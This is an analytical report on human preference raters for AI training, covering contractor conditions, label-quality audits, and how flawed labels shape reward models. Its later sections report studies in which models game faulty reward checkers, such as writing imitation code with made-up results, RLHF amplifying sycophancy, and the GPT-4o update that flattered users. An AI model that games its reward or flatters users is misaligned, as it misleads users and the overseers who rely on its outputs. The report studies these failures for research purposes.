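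These accounts suggest that some bad labels come from raters who want to check an answer and have the skill to do so, but don't have time. In a company's records, these raters would look disengaged because they finish quickly and miss errors they could have found. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't help them much unless it came with a longer deadline. Fast work by commercial raters is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped trying.

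### Agreement under pressure

GlobalLogic gives some cases to more than one rater, and raters who disagree meet to settle on an answer. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering person would bully the other into changing their ratings. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told her that such discussion can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. A rater who doesn't understand the astrophysics will presumably give way to one who sounds as if they do. That rater is deferring to a colleague instead of an AI, and the final labels agree more than the raters' own opinions did.

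Accuracy targets may have a similar effect. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. Few people could reach 97% on hard factual questions, so "accuracy" here probably means agreement with a reviewer or with the guidelines. If so, raters who fear for their jobs would have reason to give the answer they expect from the reviewer, whether or not they think it is right.

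Reviewers may also lack the expertise to judge a response. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. Managers sometimes discouraged appeals and told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks. Other workers said they got no explanation when a company rejected their work, which left them unable to learn from the rejection. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.

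### Hiring people who know the subject

AI companies have increasingly turned to specialists. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), explains that chatbots trained on simple ratings became good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be very useful. Models improved faster at programming, where a computer can test whether code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

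The article follows a worker called Katya, who joined a project run by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers and long checklists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor later canceled it.

A specialist with time to think does much of the difficult judging when writing a checklist. The rater who applies it may need less expertise, because it is easier to see whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than to know that it should. But a checklist contains only what the specialist thought of, so an answer could lose points for recommending a better treatment than the one the specialist had in mind.

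The figures for specialist work come mostly from the companies that sell it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Mercor, which pays doctors and lawyers among others, was valued at $10 billion two years after its founding. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes pay of $150 an hour and more for specialist work. At that rate, $133 is less than an hour's pay, so most Mercor contractors must either earn much less per hour or work very short days.

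The total number of specialists, or of raters in general, is unknown. An organizer for the union estimated in 2025 that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused that year to disclose which annotation services they used.

Hiring specialists helps only if they get work in their specialty. The super rater who had to check astrophysics and mathematics was in GlobalLogic's more qualified group. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* describes a former English teaching assistant who worked on a question about growing black mold in different petri dishes. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology but gave nearly all of them the same tasks as everyone else.

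None of these workers describes being unable to judge an output in their own field, though some specialists probably face this already. GPT-6 Astra does far better on the GPQA science questions than people with PhDs in the relevant subject. Specialists could try harder than a generalist on such questions and still have little to add. Credentials also don't guarantee that a person makes the judgment. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

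### Whose account it is

Workers and companies both have reasons to slant these accounts, particularly on how much ratings matter. The survey of data workers was partly campaign material. In Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union's president says the survey proves members right and urges data workers to join the fight. The union tested the questions on its own members, then recruited respondents through worker networks and social media, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The press reports also overlap, since Rachael Sawyer, a rater whom Bansal quotes at length, appears in Fraizer's article as a supporter of the union campaign.

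Google has an interest in not being treated as the raters' employer. It told Fraizer that the raters are employees of Hitachi, not of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In January 2025, the US labor board had ruled that Google jointly employed a different group of contractors, which would have forced it to bargain with them, but a court nullified the ruling in April. Google therefore has a reason to describe ratings as one data point among many rather than as essential to its product, and a union has the opposite incentive.

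The evidence is strongest for the December 2024 instruction, because TechCrunch saw the text and Google defended the wording without disputing it. The evidence for the time limits is mainly workers' testimony, but people at several contractors have described similar pressure since 2023.

Interviews may not show how hard most raters try, because raters who speak to journalists are unlikely to be typical. Those who click at random have little reason to give interviews. Jackson-Artis, by contrast, said she pictured somebody in a car, newly diagnosed with bladder cancer, searching for the information she was editing. Most of the workers Bansal interviewed avoided chatbots or blocked AI summaries because they knew how companies made these products. Such workers seem unlikely to defer to Gemini, though disillusionment could make them less willing to spend unpaid time correcting it.

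Allison Harbin, a former rater with a PhD in English, told the *Monitor* that academics were giving "the rubber stamp" to plagiarism and inaccurate responses because they couldn't reliably afford food. If she meant this literally, those raters were competent to see what was wrong with the answers and approved them because they needed the job. She may have meant only that their credentials made the product look respectable.

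## Audits of preference data

Raters who guess, or who approve answers without reading them, should leave signs of it in their labels. Auditors can check for this by measuring how often raters agree with each other or with an expert, how often one rater makes the same choice twice and, if the software recorded it, how much of each output the rater read. With public data, they can usually measure only agreement between people, because widely used datasets seldom include the same output rated twice by the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

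### What an agreement rate can hide

The labelers who ranked outputs for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. For the helpful and harmless dataset that Anthropic released the same year, de Langis and colleagues cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Coin flips would have given 50%.

An agreement rate of 63% could arise in at least three ways. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and every rater studies both answers and recognizes the better one about 76% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters then both pick the better answer in 57% of pairs and both pick the worse one in 6%, so they agree in 63%. The rate is the same if raters can always recognize the better answer but flip a coin on about half the pairs because they aren't paying attention. It is also the same if neither answer is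 better and careful raters split 76 to 24 on every pair because their tastes differ. An auditor who has only the agreement rate can't tell inability, low effort and differences in taste apart.

Other researchers have had people relabel some of Anthropic's pairs. De Langis and colleagues did this with their 300 Prolific participants, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, with another 50. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science graduate students label 720 pairs, with two students per pair. Recent audits also cover harder material. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare AI-written research ideas, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 practicing lawyers compare AI-written legal work.

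| Material | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT outputs, 2022 | Two labelers | about 73% |
| Anthropic pairs, 2022 | A researcher and the original crowdworker | 63% |
| Anthropic pairs, 2025 | A Prolific rater and the original crowdworker | 59% |
| Anthropic pairs, 2026 | A Prolific rater and the original crowdworker | 56% |
| Anthropic pairs, 2025 | Two graduate students | 59% |
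| Research ideas, 2026 | Two people | 44% |
| Legal work, 2026 | A lawyer and the majority of the other lawyers | 66.2% |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline since 2022. The graduate students could answer that they had no preference, and for the 59% figure, it was counted as a disagreement if one student chose A and the other had no preference. If only opposite choices count as disagreements, agreement in the same labels is 81%. For the research ideas, that change raises agreement from 44% to 90%.

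The number of options also affects how often raters would agree by chance. Kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The students chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%. Random choices in those proportions would match 36% of the time, so the students' 59% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.26 if the two options were equally popular. By this measure, the students agreed with each other more than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers, although the students' raw agreement rate was lower.

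The lawyers' 66.2% measures agreement with a majority, which is easier to reach than agreement with one other person. If opinion splits two to one on every comparison, each lawyer has a 67% chance of siding with the majority, but two lawyers picked at random agree only 56% of the time. On the other hand, the lawyers mostly saw different texts, because Yang and colleagues had an AI model write 50 versions of each piece of work at each of three intended levels of quality. The 66.2% is therefore how often a lawyer preferred the same level as the majority.

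Unlike the Gemini raters after December 2024, these lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise. They chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison against a suggested limit of 20. The better versions were usually longer. After reversing which version was longer in 300 comparisons, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more, but Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers' speed may partly reflect rules of thumb, which can produce agreement by themselves.

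### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better.

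The participants only had to say which answer they would rather receive, so a competence gap can't explain much of this inconsistency. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even so, it is far below the 99% assumed for a careful rater in the earlier self-consistency monitoring example. A company that expected 99% would accuse many careful people of guessing.

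Dsouza and Kovatchev's students labeled each pair of responses twice, once by choosing between the two and once by scoring each separately. A student's choices matched their own scores 60% of the time, only slightly more often than they matched another student's choices. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, and the students favored opposite responses under the two methods on only 12% of pairs.

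If some pairs had been too hard for these students, the same pairs should have caused disagreement in both formats. But disagreement in one format had a correlation of only about 0.2 with disagreement in the other. With two students per pair, chance has a large effect on which pairs look difficult, so this is only weak evidence against a competence gap.

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answer. After each choice, participants explained it on a new page. In 200 cases, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of those cases. Some praised the rejected response in detail, and their explanations were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write.

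Disengagement may not fully explain this result, because 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Nine who had reported nothing at the time described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have read both responses carefully and found them about equally good. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, suggest asking for written reasons to discourage thoughtless votes. The result weakens that safeguard, because people can evidently write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make.

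An audit of preference data could combine several checks, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did for ratings of how similar two AI responses were. Raters sometimes saw two identical responses, and in the first round they gave these the top score all 16 times. They were also highly consistent when they saw a pair again much later in the opposite order. Yet the correlation between different raters' scores for overall similarity was only 0.47. The raters were evidently paying attention and had stable views, so most of their disagreement probably came from different ideas of what makes two texts similar.

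### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues, in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, ask whether ratings express preferences at all. They place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes, a term from political science, are answers that people give without having an opinion. Constructed preferences fall in the middle. People form them on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, so a new wording can change them. Genuine preferences stay fairly stable. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers ratings by people who misread the output or misunderstood the task.

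The paper proposes four measures of consistency:

- Temporal consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item at different times.
- Framing consistency is how often the answer stays the same when only the wording changes.
- Order consistency is how often it stays the same when the two outputs swap places.
- Cross-item consistency is how well a rater's answers to related items fit together.

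On a 100-point scale, the researchers treat scores within about 15 points of each other as the same.

They applied the first measure to PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with AI models and scored the replies. They found 44 cases in which one rater had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. In one of the artifacts, the model had only repeated the user's words, and the rater scored this reply 91 on one occasion and 50 on another. The rater probably hadn't read the reply carefully when giving it 91.

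These categories depend on the researchers' interpretation. They looked for non-attitudes mainly in content that seemed to give nobody a reason for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. A bored rater who entered any number to finish the task would leave the same record as a rater with no opinion.

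The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper gives two estimates of the share of similar pairs in PRISM that are inconsistent, 20% in the main text and 55% in an appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. In about half of the inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure, the replies were not identical, so some of those pairs may have deserved different scores.

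To study framing, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues consider three pairs of these prompts equivalent. Raters' scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

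The large gaps were most common on technical subjects. They occurred for 5% of raters on two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but for 22% on a pair about software security and 24% on the reactor pair. Some raters may have lacked the competence to recognize that the two reactor requests were equivalent. But nearly everyone scored both Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for a large difference.

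### Did removing inconsistent raters change the verdicts?

The paper's abstract reports that filtering out the least consistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures depend on a measure called the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

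$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the rater's scores}}$$

The ratio is near 1 when the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts, and well below 1 when the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

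The 18.6% is harder to reconstruct. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The two counts total 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

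The ratio may also penalize careful raters. Li and colleagues generated prompts that range from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should give very different scores to prompts on the same theme. Someone who gives a high score to everything that mentions children would look more consistent on that theme than someone who distinguishes a parent's question from a predator's. The first rater would also give higher scores on average, which could explain why the consistent raters seemed stricter, even if both groups took equal care.

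Ghafouri and colleagues give no figures for the raters who were inconsistent despite passing attention checks. They found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio. The ratios formed a continuous range without a separate group of bad raters, so a company couldn't solve the problem by dismissing a few people. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labels would improve a reward model.

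### How much raters read

Records of what raters read come closer to measuring effort. In the blurred-text experiment by de Langis and colleagues, participants paused the mouse on about 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. Skipping the other words wasn't necessarily neglect, because readers normally skip words such as "the". Participants returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They also left more of the rejected response unread, which makes sense if they had already read enough to rule it out.

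Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, so the researchers could compare raters who agreed with raters who didn't.

| | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words they paused on | 58% | 57% |
| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Moves between prompt and responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, while those in the other two rows are small but statistically reliable. Raters who disagreed also went back and forth between the two responses more often, but returning to any section was more common among those who agreed, perhaps because they were confirming a choice they had already made.

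Raters who disagreed had read no fewer words than those who agreed, which suggests that the disagreement didn't come mainly from raters skipping the responses. Much of it probably came from pairs that were hard to decide. This is the best evidence from an audit that low agreement needn't mean low effort.

The study has limits, though. People may read more carefully when they have to uncover the text and know that someone is recording them. The researchers also excluded the 1.9% of trials in which participants read less than a tenth of the words. And agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, since three people who all skip the end of a response could all choose an answer with a serious mistake in its last paragraph.

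### Disagreement over taste, values and unclear tasks

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful and competent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how common particular causes are in two preference datasets. Raters had clearly diverging preferences on 39% of the response pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair.

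| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The last row is the closest to a competence gap, because raters may disagree when only some of them notice an error.

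The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or format, so the researchers could have found a plausible reason for disagreement even where one rater had clicked at random. Their list of causes does not include carelessness. It would help to know how often the same differences occur in pairs on which all the raters agreed.

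Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that careful people disagree. They recruited four committed computer science undergraduates, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, for qualities such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apathetic votes on such questions are often indistinguishable from sincere ones. They suggest looking at all of a person's votes together, since people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

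Li and colleagues likewise regard disagreement about harm as a sign of differing values and experience. In their data, people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But the traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. These shares were bound to be small because most of the variation came from the prompts. Still, carelessness, misunderstanding and unmeasured values could account for much of the disagreement between raters.

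### Distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose another cause in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*: raters under sustained stress, for example from weeks of reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, that answer's overall share of choices rises by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points.

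Collecting more labels would not remove such a shift. Agreement checks might also miss it, because raters who work for the same company on the same material could all shift in the same direction.

This hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence from preference raters is lacking, and they rely mostly on reports about content moderators. But they make predictions that a company could check. The preference for comforting answers should grow with a rater's exposure to disturbing material and be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness. The hypothesis becomes less likely if raters' choices stay stable within sessions and over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. Boredom or fatigue would presumably affect labels on every subject, which would help distinguish them from the effect of disturbing material.

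### An audit that could separate the causes

None of these audits can distinguish low effort from inability, because none varied how much expertise the outputs required while also measuring effort. They also can't show whether label quality falls as models improve, because each used different raters, material and rules.

Even under identical rules, a fall in agreement would not show that raters had become less careful or competent, because agreement also falls when outputs become closer in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two outputs differ in reward by 2, raters choose the better one 88% of the time, so two raters agree 79% of the time. If the model behind the worse output improves until the difference is 1, agreement drops to 61%.

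A better audit would hide test pairs in ordinary rating work. Each pair would be a sound answer and a copy with one planted error, so the company would know which was better and the two would match in length and style. The company could then control how much worse the flawed copy was, even as models improved.

Some of the errors should take no expertise to spot, such as a date that contradicts an earlier sentence. The company would plant these in answers on familiar subjects and on subjects far outside the rater's field. Raters who miss them everywhere are probably not reading closely. Raters who catch them in a recipe but miss them in an answer about cardiology may have stopped trying because the subject is beyond them.

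Difficult text is more tiring to read, so raters may miss errors because they put in less effort as well as because they lack knowledge. To distinguish the two, an audit of cardiology answers would have to plant some simple errors and some that only a specialist would recognize. It would also have to record raters' reading and searching, and offer a bonus and more time on a random half of the batches. If raters catch more of the simple errors with the bonus, they had been holding back effort. A rater who reads closely and catches the simple errors but misses the specialized ones, with or without the bonus, lacks the knowledge to judge the answers.

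The company would also give every new group of raters the same set of old pairs, mixed in with the new ones, to detect changes over time. If accuracy fell only on the new pairs, the outputs would have become harder to judge. If it fell on both, the cause would be the raters or their working conditions.

To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, a company would need to audit about 1,250 labels in each condition, and more if each rater supplied many of them. At 50 cents per label, the example price Ghafouri and colleagues use, each condition would cost $625. Auditing specialists would cost more because someone has to plant the difficult errors.

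Judging individual raters is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. But a rater who would repeat 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats, and 50% is what someone flipping a coin would score on average.

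## What disengaged ratings do to preference data and trained models

A company may be able to train a good model even if it can't tell why its labels are wrong. Raters' mistakes mostly cancel out in a large dataset when they point in different directions. But if many raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference, and collecting more labels only makes that preference look better established.

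### Guessing and following polish

Suppose many raters compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one, and engaged raters pick the correct one 75% of the time. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

$$r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{polished}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the share of raters who pick the correct answer. With p at 75%, the learned gap is ln 3, or 1.10.

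Now suppose 40% of the raters guess. Out of every 100 raters, the 60 engaged ones make 45 correct picks and the 40 guessers make 20, so p falls to 65% and the gap to 0.62. The reward model still favors the correct answer, but less strongly. Guessing barely affects a majority vote. Among 101 independent raters, about 66 pick the correct answer on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the correct answer wins more than 99% of the time.

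Suppose instead that 60% of the raters judge by polish and pick the correct answer only 20% of the time. They supply 12 correct picks per 100 raters and the 40 engaged raters supply 30, so p is 42% and the gap is −0.32. The reward model therefore scores the wrong answer higher. A majority of 101 raters is right about 5% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 would almost never be right.

These two cases also differ in how many raters are at fault, so the table compares equal shares.

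| Raters at fault | What they do | Correct picks | Learned gap | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 1.10 | almost always |
| 40% | Guess | 65% | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| 60% | Guess | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 40% | Follow polish | 53% | 0.12 | 73% |
| 60% | Follow polish | 42% | −0.32 | 5% |

Guessers can't reverse the preference, however many there are, while raters who pick the more polished answer reverse it once they make up more than 45% of the total. Companies rarely collect 101 labels for one pair, but training a reward model on thousands of similar pairs has much the same effect.

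When raters favor polished outputs, their reason for doing so doesn't change the effect on the model. The damage depends on whether raters make the same errors, though whether they tried matters when a company decides how to fix its labels. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference worth training on. Bradley-Terry and similar models can't distinguish such a preference from answers that merely track the wording or the order of the outputs.

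Guessing does more harm if raters guess only on the hard pairs. Suppose raters value correctness at 1.10 and neat formatting at 0.8, and always judge formatting well. A correct, plain answer then beats a wrong, neat one. If 40% of raters guess whenever correctness is hard to check, the learned value of correctness falls to 0.62, and the wrong, neat answer wins. Real errors do seem to cluster on hard pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which puts the noise in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset at 39%, notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

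### Reward models trained on bad labels

To test how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset and trained two kinds of model on the result, one larger than the other. In the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were swapped. In the larger model, it halved at 33%. Since a guesser picks the original label half the time, these figures correspond to about a third and two-thirds of raters guessing. In the worked example, the gap halves when 46% of raters guess, which is between the two.

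With 10% of labels swapped, the usual quality measure, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than random choice, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a company that tracked only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

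Randomly swapping labels also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. Random swaps don't favor long responses, so this tendency presumably came from the model or the training method. When raters guess, the reward model may therefore rely more on some default preference, such as one for length.

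Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by the gap in reward within each pair. Swapping labels on the pairs with the widest gap left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the narrowest gap nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% for labels that were pure noise. This resembles raters who are consistently wrong on the hardest pairs more than raters who guess on them, because guessers would still get half of them right. A pair with a narrow gap also isn't necessarily hard for people to judge.

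*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some preference labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with known answers. Accuracy averaged 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them random and 76% with half. When the random share rose from a quarter to half, accuracy fell from 72% to 62% on reasoning but only from 88.5% to 87.8% on safety. The random labels did the most harm on reasoning, where a competence gap is likely.

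In the same experiment, one systematic error did almost no damage. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 85% when the researchers shifted how strongly raters seemed to prefer one response. A rater who calls every small improvement a large one exaggerates the difference but still trains the model to favor the better response.

### What training does with a consistent mistake

A reward model is only the intermediate step, and the next stage can enlarge its errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of that stage, in which the trained model produces each answer y with probability

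$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π_base is the model before this training, r is the learned reward and β measures how hard the company trains. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the polished, wrong answer and the plain, correct one. With the reversed gap of 0.32, it gives the wrong answer 58% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters' 58 to 42 split. That rises to 83% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

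When raters guess, the gap of 0.62 favors the correct answer, and the model gives that answer 96% of the time at β = 5. A company can therefore compensate for guessing by training harder or buying more labels, but doing either worsens any error the raters share.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what users believe even when they are wrong. They had public reward models score 128 responses to each of many questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. Half of the responses agreed with the user and half corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they then had a model generate several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers were more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. The experiment doesn't show whether the original raters were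 careless, mistaken or trying to be kind.

A bias toward style can grow in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that reward models and AI judges choose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and traces such biases to imbalances in the training data. They are hard to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that made reward models less dependent on length, but both also made the models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

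Experiments with automatic checkers make it easier to isolate the effect of a consistent mistake, because the researchers know what the checker gets wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced errors into the program that marked the answers. When the program made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level. When it accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the outcome depended on the word.

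With "Certainly", the model started with the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but it stopped improving because everything it wrote now earned a reward. With "python", it wrote imitation computer code followed by a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

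The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A very low rate could still lead to collapse, and in one comparison, a lopsided error caused collapse while a symmetrical version with a higher error rate only stopped progress early. The damage depended on whether the model could find the mistake and repeat it. A polished tone is easy to find and repeat, so models seem likely to exploit it too. However, these checkers applied their rules without exception, and a mixed group of raters would not.

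Random errors can also do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

### When raters repeat what a model already favors

Deference can produce a shared error that matches an AI's own mistakes, mainly when the rater consults a chatbot or sees an AI's suggestion.

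Suppose raters who work alone are right on 75% of pairs, with independent errors. Two of them then agree 62.5% of the time. If 60% of raters start copying the same chatbot, which is also right on 75% of pairs, the average label is no more accurate than before. But two raters are both copiers 36% of the time, and copiers always agree with each other, so overall agreement rises to 76%. A majority vote of 101 raters is now right on only 75% of pairs, because the copiers outvote everyone else whenever the chatbot is wrong. An auditor who saw the higher agreement might still conclude that the raters had become more careful.

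Schroeder and colleagues found a similar rise in agreement when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, though nobody knew which of the annotators' labels were correct.

If a company trains on labels that raters copied from a chatbot, its model moves toward whatever that chatbot favors. Both answers in the next batch are then more likely to reflect those preferences, and raters may check them with a newer chatbot that has learned the same ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models favor the writing style of their own model family, which could speed this up. Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers became more persuasive in their experiment, though others have disputed its training setup. If that also happens here, raters are even less likely to interrupt the process. Nobody seems to have tested the whole loop with human raters.

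There is better evidence on the loop without people, in which models supply their own labels. In one method, a model answers each question many times and earns a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help in short runs or on small sets of questions. In one study, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse on larger datasets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising.

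Using several AI judges helps less than one might hope, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and so were worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set.

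The formula also applies to people. If 101 raters' errors had a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because many of the raters used the same chatbot, the group would provide about as much information as five independent raters.

Better judges had more errors in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were about as informative as 1.4 independent judges. A rater who checks one leading chatbot's verdict against another's may therefore become more confident without learning much.

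### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

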